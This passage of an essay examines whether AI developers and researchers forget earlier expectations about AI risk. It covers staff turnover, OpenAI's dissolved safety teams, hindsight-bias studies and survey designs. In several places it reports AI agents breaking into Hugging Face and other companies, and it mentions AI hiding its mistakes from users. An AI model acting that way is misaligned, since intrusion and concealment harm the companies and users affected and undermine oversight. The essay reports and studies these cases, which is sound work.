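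New technology probably makes much of the older technical skill in AI less valuable, so a company loses less of use when experienced people leave. Few developers would benefit today from someone's skill at training the models of 2019. This loss of value is less clear for expectations. If someone thought in 2019 that AI systems might one day hide their mistakes from users, newer models have made that concern more relevant.

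### Production skill and a sense of danger

Most of this research measures how fast people work, but an organization can become faster while its products become more dangerous, as the Liberty ships show. An earlier paper, Thompson (1997), *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, examines Calship, one of the largest yards. Output per worker there rose impressively, but much of the increase went together with heavier investment in equipment and a decline in quality, so output alone would be a misleading measure of how much the yard had learned. Thompson measured quality by the chance that a ship would develop fractures serious enough to threaten the lives of its crew.

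A few studies come closer to safety. *Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?* (2015) examined 2,732 quality improvement projects at 295 suppliers of a car manufacturer and found that forgetting also affected gains in quality, which at least shows that the problem isn't limited to speed.

*Physician Learning and Forgetting* studied individual US military doctors whose combat deployments interrupted their normal practice more or less at random. In the first two months after surgeons came back, 48% more of their patients than usual had to return to hospital. The surgeons' performance was back to normal within six months. Obstetricians, however, performed more caesarean sections than before for up to nine months, which the study interprets as a deeper change in clinical judgement. If so, judgement about when to intervene took longer to recover than surgical skill. This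 is only one comparison between two specialties, but judging an AI incident is more like deciding when to intervene than like performing surgery.

NASA is the best-documented case of an organization losing its sense of danger. In February 2003, the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged a wing. The original design requirements did not allow the tank to shed foam that could hit the shuttle. But the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that foam had come off on 65 of the 79 missions for which there were pictures. As shuttles kept landing safely, engineers and managers came to treat the foam as a maintenance problem.

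The board saw a strong resemblance to the loss of the shuttle Challenger 17 years earlier, when NASA had also got used to damaged seals in the booster rockets. It concluded that NASA had not demonstrated the characteristics of a learning organization. It also compared NASA with the US Navy's nuclear reactor programme, which did more to retain what it knew. The Navy recorded the reasons for every technical requirement and kept each director in post for at least eight years. By 2003, it had also taught more than 5,000 of its people about the Challenger accident.

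The case does not show that turnover was to blame. NASA had cut the shuttle workforce deeply in the 1990s, and the board thought this had weakened the programme, but many people who remembered Challenger still worked there in 2003. Many of those who accepted the foam loss had watched it become normal over successive missions. An AI developer has the opposite staffing problem, with many newcomers and few people who have been there long enough to remember its early years. NASA's experience suggests that having more long-serving staff would not necessarily protect it.

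The board's comparison of the Navy and NASA is more useful for its detail about requirements. A rule such as "the tank must not shed foam" is easy to waive after 50 safe landings. If the designers also recorded what they thought foam could do to a wing, an engineer who later wants to waive the rule has to rebut that reason. This is plausible, but the two organizations differ in so many other ways that the comparison cannot show how much the records contributed.

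### Departures and dissolved teams at OpenAI

OpenAI has the most public record of safety staff leaving of any developer. Since the start of 2024, it has also dissolved at least three teams concerned with the long-term effects of its work.

The largest was the Superalignment team, which OpenAI announced in July 2023 in *Introducing Superalignment*. The company thought AI much smarter than humans could arrive within the decade, gave the team four years to work out how to control it, and promised it 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. The team lasted until May 2024, when its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left and OpenAI moved the remaining members into other research groups.

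In October 2024, Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on how ready it was for highly capable AI, also left, and the company split up his AGI Readiness team. In February 2026, OpenAI disbanded Mission Alignment, a small team set up in 2024 to help employees and the public understand the company's mission. When most of a company's staff joined in the past year, a team like this is one of the more obvious ways to pass on what earlier employees thought they were there to do.

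The departing staff gave various reasons. Leike criticized OpenAI for putting "shiny products" ahead of safety, according to Nolan's 2025 article, and complained that his team had struggled to get computing power. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who left in spring 2024, said he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for the most advanced AI, but he left mainly to publish freely and be more independent. John Schulman, a co-founder who took over the alignment work after Leike, left for Anthropic in August 2024. He wanted to concentrate on alignment research, and said a lack of support for it at OpenAI was not his reason for leaving.

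These statements show what some people expected of the company at the time and where they thought it fell short. They are a poor guide to why people leave in general, because those who leave for more money or a shorter commute rarely write about it publicly. French-Owen, who says his own exit involved no personal drama, thinks about 70% of departures among OpenAI's leaders happened simply because their jobs had changed so much in two or three years. That is only his guess, but he worked there, unlike most readers of the resignation posts.

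Critics may also have kept quiet. In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign agreements under which they could lose their vested shares if they criticized the company. OpenAI then said it would not enforce these terms and released former employees from them. Statements from before that date probably contain fewer complaints than people had.

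If a company dissolves a team but its members move to other groups, the company can still draw on what they know, and safety work may benefit from being closer to the people who build the models. French-Owen reports that many people at OpenAI worked on safety in 2025, although he saw more attention to practical risks such as abuse and bioweapons than to theoretical ones such as AI systems seeking power. But newcomers use team names to work out whom to ask, and an engineer who wonders in 2026 how OpenAI once planned to control systems smarter than people will not find a Superalignment team in the company directory.

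Two former members, Leike and Schulman, went to Anthropic. Former OpenAI staff had founded that company in 2021, reportedly because they worried that OpenAI was scaling up its technology without sufficient safeguards. Some of OpenAI's early expectations about danger may therefore survive better at its main competitor than at OpenAI.

### What stayed in documents

The public part of the record has survived well. Anyone can still read the Superalignment announcement, the team's published research, the successive versions of OpenAI's framework for dangerous capabilities, and what Leike and Brundage wrote when they left. Anthropic also keeps old versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy online.

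The internal record is probably much richer but harder to use. French-Owen writes that OpenAI ran almost entirely on the messaging service Slack, and that he received about ten emails in his time there. Slack messages are dated, so they would give an investigator with access excellent evidence of what people expected before an incident. A new employee is unlikely to come across them, because she would need access to the right channels and would have to know what to search for. Some things were never written down. When French-Owen arrived in 2024 and asked about the research plan for the next quarter, his colleagues told him there wasn't one, though by 2025 there was.

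Outsiders also see less than they used to. French-Owen says that most of OpenAI's safety work goes unpublished, and thinks the company should release more of it. Nolan's 2026 article reports that in 2025 DeepMind introduced stricter internal reviews of research papers and a six-month embargo on some generative AI papers. The new rules made it harder to publish studies that exposed weaknesses in its products. An embargo only delays a paper, so it does little damage to the long-term record. A paper that is never published leaves a gap in that record, which is harder to fill once its authors have left.

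OpenAI's announcement of its Superalignment team records the 20% figure for the computing power it promised the team and the four-year deadline. In May 2024, Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and never delivered the full amount. By Zeki's and SignalFire's figures, only 6% or 7% of OpenAI's research staff in August 2026 were there when the company made the promise, and about 14% were there when it dissolved the team. The rest can look up the promise, but to find out how seriously people inside the company took it in 2023, they would have to ask someone who was there, and many of those people now work elsewhere.

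## Checking whether long-serving researchers remember their own earlier views

Many people who had expectations about AI in 2021 still work in the field, so an investigator can ask them what they expected. Their answers are likely to be wrong in a predictable direction. Since the 1970s, psychologists have found that people tend to remember their old predictions as closer to what happened, and their old opinions as closer to what they think now, than they really were. An investigator could easily test AI researchers for this by asking them what they used to think and comparing their answers with what they wrote at the time.

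### Predictions after the outcome is known

The classic experiment, described in *I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974; published as a journal article in 1975), used President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. Before the trips, students at two Israeli universities estimated the probability of 15 possible outcomes of each, such as Nixon meeting Mao Zedong at least once. Fischhoff and Beyth later asked the students, without warning, to recall their estimates. Students who couldn't remember were asked to give the probability they would have given on the eve of the trip. Fischhoff and Beyth waited until after this to ask which events the students thought had happened, because asking earlier would have reminded them of the outcomes.

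For events they believed had happened, 74% of the students mostly remembered giving a higher probability than they had. For events they believed had not happened, 57% mostly remembered giving a lower one. Random errors would produce about 50%, so the second result is weak. Both figures leave out students whose errors were evenly split between too high and too low.

For events that had happened, the share of students with the bias was 67% after two weeks and 84% after several months. The 84% is less reliable than it looks, because it counts most of the students twice, once for each trip, and its difference from 67% falls just short of conventional statistical significance. For events that had not happened, the share fell with time, from 64% to 51%. The Center for the Study of Intelligence (1999), part of the CIA, tells analysts that the bias grew for both kinds of event, which doesn't match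 these figures.

Fischhoff and Beyth also fitted lines to the students' median recollections. The lines imply that a student who had given an event a 30% chance would remember saying about 65% if she believed it had happened, and about 26% if she believed it had not.

This gap probably exaggerates the effect of knowing the outcome. Suppose a student thought all along that Nixon would very likely meet Mao, but carelessly wrote 30%. When she reconstructed her answer later, she would probably write a much higher number, even if she had never heard whether they met. The students had thought most of the events that happened were likely, so slips like this would widen the gap between the two lines even without hindsight. The percentages of students are less affected by this problem, because careless answers can be too high as well as too low.

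The students reported that 10% of the events they had originally given no chance of happening did happen. When they later recalled their predictions, they remembered giving a probability below 30% to hardly any of the events that had happened. Someone who forgets her surprises in this way has less reason to doubt her next prediction.

Fischhoff and Beyth's explanation is that once people know something happened, they can easily see why, while the reasons to expect something else fade. When they try to recall their earlier view, they start from their current one and don't adjust far enough. An AI researcher who knows that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face can list several reasons something like it was bound to happen, and may find it hard to believe that she once gave it a 5% chance.

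Giroux, Derksen and colleagues (2022), in *Hindsight Bias and COVID-19*, found the same kind of error during the pandemic. In the summer of 2020, 175 people in Canada and the United States forecast how many cases and deaths six countries would have. Eight to ten weeks later, they learned the current counts and tried to recall their forecasts, and their recollections shifted towards the real numbers. Yet they rated the pandemic as something they could not have foreseen, and these ratings generally did not change between the two occasions. Asking AI researchers "Did you see this coming?" would therefore be a poor substitute for asking them what they predicted.

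Studies find a modest hindsight bias on average. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found a mean effect of 0.39 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 65th percentile. The effect was smaller for real events than for almanac questions, but no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it. An earlier review, *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), reported a correlation of 0.17, which is nearly the same size of effect. It estimated that the bias might change the decisions of between none and about a quarter of people, depending on the task.

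These averages mix recall experiments with others in which people only estimate what they would have said without knowing the outcome. The replication record has the same limitation. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists three attempts to repeat a separate experiment by Fischhoff, in which people read about obscure historical events and judged how likely each outcome had been. One attempt, with 890 participants, succeeded and found a fairly large effect of 0.60 standard deviations. The other two failed. The averages and replications are weak evidence on whether people misremember their own predictions, and the Nixon and COVID-19 studies are better evidence.

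### Opinions after people change their minds

People also misremember their opinions on questions that no event has settled. PsyBlog's *Our Secret Attitude Changes* (2007) describes a 1973 experiment by Goethals and Reckman, who asked high school students for their views on several social issues, including whether to bus children between schools to promote racial integration. A couple of weeks later, the students discussed busing in small groups. One member of each group secretly worked for the experimenters and argued persuasively against the others' position.

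Many of the students changed their minds. The experimenters then asked them to recall their original answers and warned that they would check. A control group that had not had the discussion remembered its answers well. According to Nisbett and Wilson's summary in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), students who had originally supported busing remembered having, on the whole, opposed it. Those who had opposed it remembered being much more favourable than they had been.

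This result is dramatic, but it comes from teenagers who had just lost an argument about a subject they may not have thought much about before. A later pair of studies by Wolfe and Williams found a similar error with a gentler method. The British Psychological Society reports that the researchers asked more than 200 undergraduates whether spanking is an effective way to discipline children, and later gave them an article for or against it. Wolfe told their university, Grand Valley State, that students who read an article against their own view moved towards the middle. When these students tried to remember their views from two months earlier, their answers were much closer to their new belief.

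The best evidence over a longer period comes from American politics. Jennings, Markus and Niemi interviewed a national sample of high school seniors and their parents in 1965, and again in 1973 and 1982, for the *Youth-Parent Socialization Panel Study, 1965-1982*. Markus's 1986 paper *Stability and Change in Political Attitudes* compared people's 1982 recollections of their 1973 views with the views they had given in 1973. On specific issues, such as the rights of people accused of crimes, their 1982 opinions generally predicted their recollections better than their 1973 opinions did. This is closer to the situation of AI researchers than the experiments are, because the gap was nine years and people had changed their minds in the ordinary course of life.

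This is probably because people work out their past opinions from their present ones. The psychologists Ross and Conway, quoted in *Belief Change and Memory for Previous Beliefs*, write that "we fill in the gaps in memory by inferring what probably happened". Someone who can't think of a reason her view would have changed concludes that it didn't.

The same habit can make people exaggerate a change if they believe they have been through one. In another experiment, Conway and Ross found that students who had taken a study skills course remembered their earlier skills as worse than they had rated them at the time, although the course did little to improve those skills. An AI researcher who says GPT-4 made her start worrying about safety may likewise remember herself as more complacent in 2021 than she was, which would be a memory illusion rather than personal amnesia.

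Knowing how things turned out can distort a researcher's memory of what she predicted, for example about AI agents breaking into companies. This can't happen with her memory of how likely she thought it was that AI would cause human extinction, because that question is still open. But if she has become less worried since, she may still assume that she was never very worried.

### A recall test for AI researchers

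Davies and Roy-Stang (2025) reviewed biases that might affect AI developers and safety researchers and suggested experiments to find out whether they do. A test of recall could follow the studies above quite closely.

The investigator first needs a dated statement, precise enough to score, from the person she wants to test. Such statements are hard to find. The Center for the Study of Intelligence describes an attempt to repeat the Nixon study with intelligence analysts, which required numerical estimates of events whose outcome was later clear. CIA estimates seldom met both conditions, and the author found only a few analysts to ask. Their answers leaned in the expected direction, but he admits that the results were not clear-cut.

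She should then ask her questions in this order:

1. What did you think about this at the time, and how sure are you that you remember?
2. Have you reread or discussed what you wrote since?
3. What do you think about it now?
4. As far as you know, what has happened?

Whoever runs the check should show the researcher her old statement only at the end. *Belief Change and Memory for Previous Beliefs* found that people who were told what they had previously believed changed their minds less, apparently because they wanted to look consistent. Seeing her old forecast first would spoil the memory test, and it may also lead the researcher to misreport her current view.

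Researchers asked to recall their earlier views must be allowed to answer "I don't remember." Fischhoff and Beyth told students to reconstruct any probability they had forgotten, so their results mix people who knew they were guessing with people who were sure of a wrong number, and only the second group's errors resemble personal amnesia.

Here is an example with invented numbers. In October 2021, four researchers each wrote that there was a 60% chance that a developer would stop all training for at least a month if one of its models broke into another company. All four would now say 20%. The investigator scores each one by dividing the error in recall by the real change of view:

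score = (recalled − recorded) ÷ (present − recorded)

| Researcher (invented) | Recorded in 2021 | Recalled | Present view | Score | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% | 20% | 0 | Remembers correctly |
| B | 60% | 30% | 20% | 0.75 | Remembers a view close to her present one |
| C | 60% | 80% | 20% | −0.5 | Exaggerates how much she has changed |
| D | 60% | Doesn't remember | 20% | None | Knows there is a gap |

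B is the one with signs of personal amnesia. She has lowered her estimate by 40 points but remembers lowering it by only ten.

One such answer proves very little, because the recorded number may have been rather arbitrary. Lowenthal and Loewenstein (2001) mention that the political scientist Philip Converse found people's answers to some survey questions varied almost randomly over time. If B had filled in the same form a day later in 2021, she might have written 45%. The investigator should therefore use many statements per person and include some on which the person's view has not changed. The score can't be calculated for those, since it would mean dividing by zero, but the size of the errors shows how inaccurately people remember when no new view biases their memories.

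With enough answers, she can estimate, as Markus did, how well the recorded view and the present view each predict the recalled one. If people remember well, the present view should add almost nothing to the prediction once she accounts for the recorded view.

The number of people needed is manageable. Giroux and colleagues calculated that 52 people would give an 80% chance of detecting a small-to-medium difference between the same person's earlier and later answers. The study of English nature reserves would have needed far more, partly because it compared different people.

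Getting the same people to answer twice may be the bigger problem. Only 53% of the students who made predictions about Nixon were in class for the second questionnaire, and 212 of the 444 people Giroux and colleagues contacted completed theirs. AI researchers who suspect their old predictions were embarrassing may be the least willing to take part.

### Where to find dated forecasts

Forecasting tournaments provide the most precise records. From June to October 2022, 80 experts, some of them in AI, and 89 people with a strong forecasting record took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute published the results in 2023. The dates are well suited to a baseline at the end of 2022. On average, the experts gave an 8.6% chance that an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experienced forecasters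 gave 2.3%. Google DeepMind's system reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, so an investigator could now ask the participants what they had forecast.

The institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which has repeatedly asked the same experts for new forecasts since 2025. The panel began too late to record expectations from before ChatGPT, but it will be useful for testing memory of the events of 2026. An outside investigator would need the institute's help in either case, because published averages do not show what any one person predicted.

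Two recorded forecasts can't by themselves show that a panel member has forgotten her earlier view. If she gives a 40% chance in one survey and 20% in the next, she has revised her forecast, but she may remember the 40% and have a good reason for the change. The panel could test for forgetting by asking members in a later survey, before showing them anything, what they answered a year earlier.

Most forecasting questions are also about what AI will be able to do, and fewer are about how companies or governments will react when it misbehaves. Forum posts are often a better record of how people expected them to react. In September 2023, for example, the Effective Altruism Forum held a debate about whether to pause AI development, where many people argued at length under their own names. The investigator should use archived copies where possible, because people can edit their old posts.

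Whoever runs the check should also score recall of posts more coarsely than recall of forecasts. If a researcher wrote that a pause was "very unlikely", asking him to recall an exact percentage would create an apparent memory error. He could instead choose the position he remembers holding from a short list, and two people who haven't seen his answer could independently decide which position best fits his post.

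### Testimony about a pause

*Overton window shift amnesia* gives the most direct account of personal forgetting in the field. Its author, Holly Elmore, runs PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause in AI development. She writes that when she began organizing the group, the AI safety experts around her in Berkeley told her that a pause was almost impossible, technically and politically. They also thought the risk of human extinction was too "weird" for a mass movement. About three years later, she saw polls in which Americans ranked the danger of AI above abortion or guns as an issue, and a former presidential candidate calling extinction risk the most urgent national priority. She says people quickly forget that such things ever seemed out of reach.

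Her explanation differs slightly from Ross and Conway's. She thinks people remember where they stood relative to others and then apply that relative position to today's standards. A researcher who was a little more open to a pause than her colleagues in 2023 would remember being "more in favour than most". Now that more people support a pause, the researcher would conclude that she had supported one too, even if she had only said it might be worth discussing.

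An investigator could test this by asking veterans two separate questions about their earlier views: how those views compared with their colleagues', and what they thought should happen. If Elmore is right, they should remember the comparison much more accurately.

Elmore's account is weak evidence, though, that AI researchers have forgotten anything. She doesn't name the experts or describe any of them now denying what they told her, so they may remember those conversations as well as she does. The people who once called a pause impossible and those who now take it seriously may also be different people. Elmore says she forgets less than others, but her memory of 2023 needs checking as much as theirs. She also wants readers to conclude that a pause is more achievable than it looks, and saying that everybody has forgotten how far public opinion has moved helps her make that case.

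She may still be right. People who told her a pause was impossible may well have written similar things online in 2023, and an investigator could start by looking for those statements.

Williams and Freund say they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. This could be checked in the same way if either of them wrote down an estimate before February 2026. Karnofsky's mistake about Anthropic's 2023 policy is better evidence of faulty memory, but it concerned a document, not his own expectations.

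### People who keep track of their predictions

Some AI researchers probably forget less than the people in these experiments. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, told readers of his LessWrong essay *Hindsight bias* that they have to write down their predictions in advance, and many people in AI safety took up the habit. In a public exchange that began in 2021, Paul Christiano put the chance of an AI winning a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025 at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. Others have cited these numbers so often since that neither man is likely to have forgotten them.

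The Nixon study seems to contradict the idea that stating a prediction protects people's memory of it. Fischhoff and Beyth also asked students who had made no predictions what they would have said before the trip, and these students showed the bias about as often as those who had made predictions. But the students who made predictions filled in a form in class and never saw it again. A researcher whose critics quote her forecast back at her has a very different experience. The Center for the Study of Intelligence thinks people may remember a judgement if it was precise and fairly recent, though it offers no experiment to support this.

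The retrospective *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) concludes that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, but helping them reconstruct their past perspective might. The Center for the Study of Intelligence suggests that analysts ask themselves whether the opposite outcome would have surprised them. A veteran who says she always knew OpenAI would pause some of its work after the Hugging Face break-in could ask herself how surprised she would have been if it had carried on as normal.

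Public reviews of old predictions are fairly common in AI, but they rarely test anybody's memory. In *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022), the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt reviewed forecasts he had commissioned in August 2021. The forecasters had expected the best AI system to score 12.7% on a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022, and the actual score was 50.3%. The review is a useful record of how surprising this progress was, but Steinhardt had the old numbers in front of him, so we can't tell what he or the forecasters would have remembered without them. There is no well-known case of an AI researcher writing down what she remembered predicting before looking it up, though anyone with an old blog could do this in an afternoon.

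The people who are easiest to test therefore probably remember their predictions best. If an investigator tested 50 prolific forecasters and found few errors, she would learn little about an engineer who has worked at a developer since 2019 and never published a prediction. To test people like him, she could ask volunteers to share emails, grant applications or talk slides from before 2023. Someone else should search these for statements about what AI would do, because volunteers who read their old statements before the test would see the answers.

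## Telling forgetting from a changed judgement

A group of AI researchers can become less alarmed without anyone forgetting anything. Its members may have changed their minds for good reasons, or the most worried may have left while calmer people joined. An investigator who finds that average alarm has fallen should first work out whose views account for the fall, then find out what those people know about the past.

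### Splitting a fall in average alarm

Suppose an AI company asks all its staff how worried they are about AI misbehavior, on a scale from 0 to 10, and asks again a few years later. Call the people who were there both times the stayers, and let *p* be their share of the later group. The calculation also needs four averages:

- *M*₀, the average of the whole original group
- *S*₀, the stayers' original average
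- *S*₁, the stayers' average now
- *E*₁, the average now among people who have joined the company since

The change in the company's average is then

*p*(*S*₁ − *S*₀) + *p*(*S*₀ − *M*₀) + (1 − *p*)(*E*₁ − *M*₀)

The formula is exact, because the terms cancel to leave the new average minus the old one.

Suppose a company has 100 staff whose average level of alarm is 8. Forty people with an average of 9 leave, so the 60 who stay have an average of 7.33. The company then hires 240 people with an average of 5. Meanwhile, the average among the stayers, who are now 20% of the staff, falls slightly to 7. The company's average is now 5.4.

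| Source of the change | Calculation | Effect on the average |
|---|---|---|
| Stayers changed their minds | 0.2 × (7 − 7.33) | −0.07 |
| Selective departure | 0.2 × (7.33 − 8) | −0.13 |
| New staff | 0.8 × (5 − 8) | −2.4 |
| Total | | −2.6 |

New staff account for 92% of the fall, and most of the people who were worried still are. A manager who saw only the two averages might wrongly conclude that her colleagues had stopped worrying.

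This split compares the new staff with the original group, so it shows what would have happened if the company had hired people just like the ones it started with. We could instead ask what would have happened if it had hired nobody. The average would then have fallen from 8 to 7, with departures responsible for 0.67 points and changed minds for 0.33, and hiring would explain the other 1.6. Both versions add up to 2.6, but selective departure accounts for 5% of the fall in the first and about a quarter in the second, so an investigator should say which one she is using.

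At the fastest-growing developers, long-serving staff are too few to have much effect on the average level of worry. If only 2% of Anthropic's research staff were there at the end of 2022, and each of them became five points less worried, the average would fall by only 0.1 points. Detecting personal amnesia at such a company therefore requires studying the long-serving staff separately.

### What a fresh sample leaves out

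The longest-running survey of AI researchers can't be used to tell forgetting from a changed judgement. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists four rounds, with 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. Respondents' median estimate of the chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI will be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" was 5% in both 2016 and 2022, according to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022).

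AI Impacts has kept its questions almost identical, and its *FAQ* says it can therefore report changes over time accurately. This is fair for the overall figures, but the respondents are mostly different people each time, because each round invites those who have recently published at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) says that the 2022 survey went to half the researchers who had published at two conferences the year before, while the 2023 survey went to authors from six venues. Adding venues probably had little effect on the results, since the 2023 respondents from the original two had very similar opinions to the rest. The bigger problem is that somebody who answered in 2016 and then stopped publishing would not be invited again. The median could have stayed at 5% because hardly anyone changed their mind, or because veterans became more worried while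 less worried people entered the field.

Asking respondents when they started working on AI would help a lot. In the company example, the investigator would then know *p*, *S*₁ and *E*₁, and could take *M*₀ from the earlier round. She could calculate that new staff lowered the average by 2.4 points and that the stayers account for the remaining 0.2. But she still couldn't tell whether the stayers had changed their minds or had been less worried all along, because she wouldn't know their earlier answers. She would also need to use means, since medians can't be split up this way.

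*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, says one strength of surveys is that repeating a question can capture how experts update after events such as the release of GPT-3. If each survey uses a new sample, some of the apparent updating may just reflect a change in which experts answered.

In 2019, for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues recontacted all 352 respondents from the 2016 survey and matched 49 of them to their earlier answers. In 2016 these 49 had, in aggregate, given a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task by 2062. By 2019 that date had moved 14 years later, to 2076. The usual comparison, between everyone who answered in 2016 and a new sample in 2019, showed a move of only two years, from 2058 to 2060.

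This is a good illustration but weak evidence, because the 14-year change among 49 people was not statistically significant. The new sample was also asked a question that used a less demanding definition, under which machines had to beat the median worker at over 90% of economically relevant tasks. The 49 had initially given a later date than the 2016 sample as a whole, so they may not have been typical of it. Zhang and colleagues recommend following more people for longer.

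The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel now does something like this. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 the panel's median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030. The panel could track how worried its members are in the same way.

### Cohort replacement in social attitudes

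Sociologists have studied the same problem for decades, because a country's opinions can change through cohort replacement, as older people die and younger ones grow up. After the Second World War, Western Europeans shifted from valuing economic and physical security most towards valuing free expression and political participation. The political scientists Paul Abramson and Ronald Inglehart attributed part of that shift to cohort replacement.

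A group's views can also shift because its members change their minds. In *Changing Same-Sex Marriage Attitudes in America from 1988 Through 2010* (2012), the sociologist Dawn Baunach found that support rose mostly because people of all ages changed their views, and less because younger generations replaced older ones.

Panel studies, which interview the same people repeatedly, suggest that lasting changes of mind may be unusual. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) examined 183 questions that a large American survey had put to the same people three times over four years. Much of the change didn't last, and people's answers went up and down around a fairly settled position. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people and on high-profile issues. If most adults' attitudes are this stable, large shifts in a group's attitudes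 over several decades will often depend on new people joining it.

It is unclear how well this applies to AI researchers. They are adults with professional opinions, some strongly held, which suggests their views are stable. But AI risk is a high-profile issue in their field, and they see far more new evidence about it in a year than most people see about the proper role of the courts, so they probably change their minds more often than the average survey respondent. But replacement is also much faster in AI, so it could still matter more than changed minds.

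Social surveys have another advantage over AI surveys. People born in 1950 leave their birth cohort only by dying or emigrating, so fresh samples of them in 1990 and 2010 represent nearly the same group. People who entered AI in 2019 can also leave their cohort by quitting the field. If the worried ones leave first, a fresh sample of that cohort will look calmer even if nobody in it has changed their mind.

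### A survey that can identify forgetting

Knowing whose views account for a fall in alarm doesn't show whether anyone has forgotten the earlier level. Two people who joined a developer in 2025 might both rate their alarm at 5. One knows that earlier staff were at about 8 and thinks they were too alarmed. The other assumes that everybody has always been at about 5. Their ratings affect the average equally, but only the second person has generational amnesia.

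To tell forgetting from a changed judgement, a survey has to ask people what they expected at the earlier date, what they expect now, and why their view changed. It should cover specific items with documented answers, such as the following:

| Question | Earlier date | Later date | Documented answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did Anthropic have a general commitment to pause training if the required safeguards were not ready? | September 2023 | End of February 2026 | Yes, then no |
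| Did OpenAI hold back a model, giving safety as a reason? | February 2019 | September 2026 | Yes both times |
| Did people who wrote about warning shots expect one to lead to a strong response? | End of 2022 | Each respondent's own expectation today | They disagreed in 2022 |

Asking about one item that changed and one that didn't catches respondents who assume everything used to be stricter. On warning shots, the answers "nearly everyone expected a strong response" and "nobody did" are both wrong. All three questions need a "don't know" option.

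Survey respondents should first say when they started working on AI, when they joined their employer and what they did before. After the items, they should say how worried they are about one concrete event, such as an AI system breaking into another company, and how worried they were at the earlier date if they were in the field by then. Those who left a dated statement can also take the recall test. Respondents whose view changed should describe both the old view and the new one before explaining the change, because explaining it first may influence what they remember.

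The answers about Anthropic's pledge can then be read using Papworth and colleagues' categories:

| Answer | Respondent | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| A pledge in 2023, none in 2026 | Anyone | No forgetting |
| No pledge in either year | Knew of the pledge in 2023 | Personal amnesia |
| No pledge in either year | Arrived later, while most who were there answer correctly | Generational amnesia |
| A pledge in both years | Knew of the pledge in 2023 | Change blindness |
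| No pledge in 2023, but one in 2026 | Knew of the pledge in 2023 | Memory illusion about a real change |
| Don't know | Anyone | A gap the person is aware of |

A memory illusion is a perceived change that didn't happen. In the question about OpenAI, someone would show it by remembering that the company held back a model in 2019 and thinking it no longer does such things. But that person may also have missed the news in September 2026, so a follow-up question should check whether they saw it.

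It is hardest to establish the readings that involve having known about the pledge, because many people who worked on AI in 2023 may never have heard of it. The investigator should look for personal amnesia only among people who worked at Anthropic then or wrote about the policy when it came out.

Veterans who remember their earlier view don't have personal amnesia about it, even if they can't give good reasons for changing it. Suppose three veterans each wrote in 2021 that their alarm was 8, and each now says 5. The first remembers the 8 and says that language models follow instructions better than she expected. The second remembers the 8 but can't say why she changed. She may have got used to the risk, which could be a problem, but it isn't amnesia. The third says he has always been at about 5, and only he shows signs of personal amnesia. People are often wrong about why they changed their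 minds, so the investigator should also ask roughly when it happened, to rule out reasons that came too late. For example, if a veteran's alarm fell in 2022, something GPT-4 did in 2023 can't be the reason.

Newcomers have no earlier view of their own to explain, so the survey can instead include a question about why they think some people used to be more worried. Someone who answers "they were imagining different systems" knows at least part of the history and disagrees with the earlier worry.

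A survey with about 97 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if, for example, 60% of veterans and 40% of newcomers knew about the pledge. But if veterans make up only 4% of the staff, a random sample would need about 2,400 people to include 97 of them. It would be much easier to invite veterans separately and adjust for their overrepresentation when calculating the company's average.

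### Revised expectations about language models

The field may have become less worried about some things because it learned something. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined programmers telling an AI to make people smile, and the AI paralysing people's faces into permanent grins. He was illustrating how hard it is to write down what we want in a form that a powerful machine won't take too literally. Language models, by contrast, learn from an enormous amount of human writing. If someone asks one how to make people smile, it won't suggest paralysis, and it can usually explain why that would be a terrible idea.

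Progress also took place in public over several years. Some early writers expected a machine to go from unimpressive to far beyond human abilities in days or weeks, perhaps before anyone outside the laboratory noticed. A researcher who held that view in 2015 and then watched several generations of chatbots arrive a few months apart had good reason to revise it. Researchers should lower their estimates in response to such evidence, and a company whose staff all did so would become calmer without any amnesia.

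People disagree about what the earlier expectation was. In October 2023, Matthew Barnett argued in the LessWrong post *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had expected specifying human values to be very difficult, and that GPT-4's ability to judge outcomes much as an ordinary person would was evidence that they had been too pessimistic. Yudkowsky and others replied that the hard part had always been making an AI care about human values, not making it understand them. *The genie knows, but doesn't care*, an essay Rob Bensinger published in 2013 before he worked at the institute, gives them some support. But both sides could quote old texts, so a survey that treated either reading as the documented answer would be taking sides.

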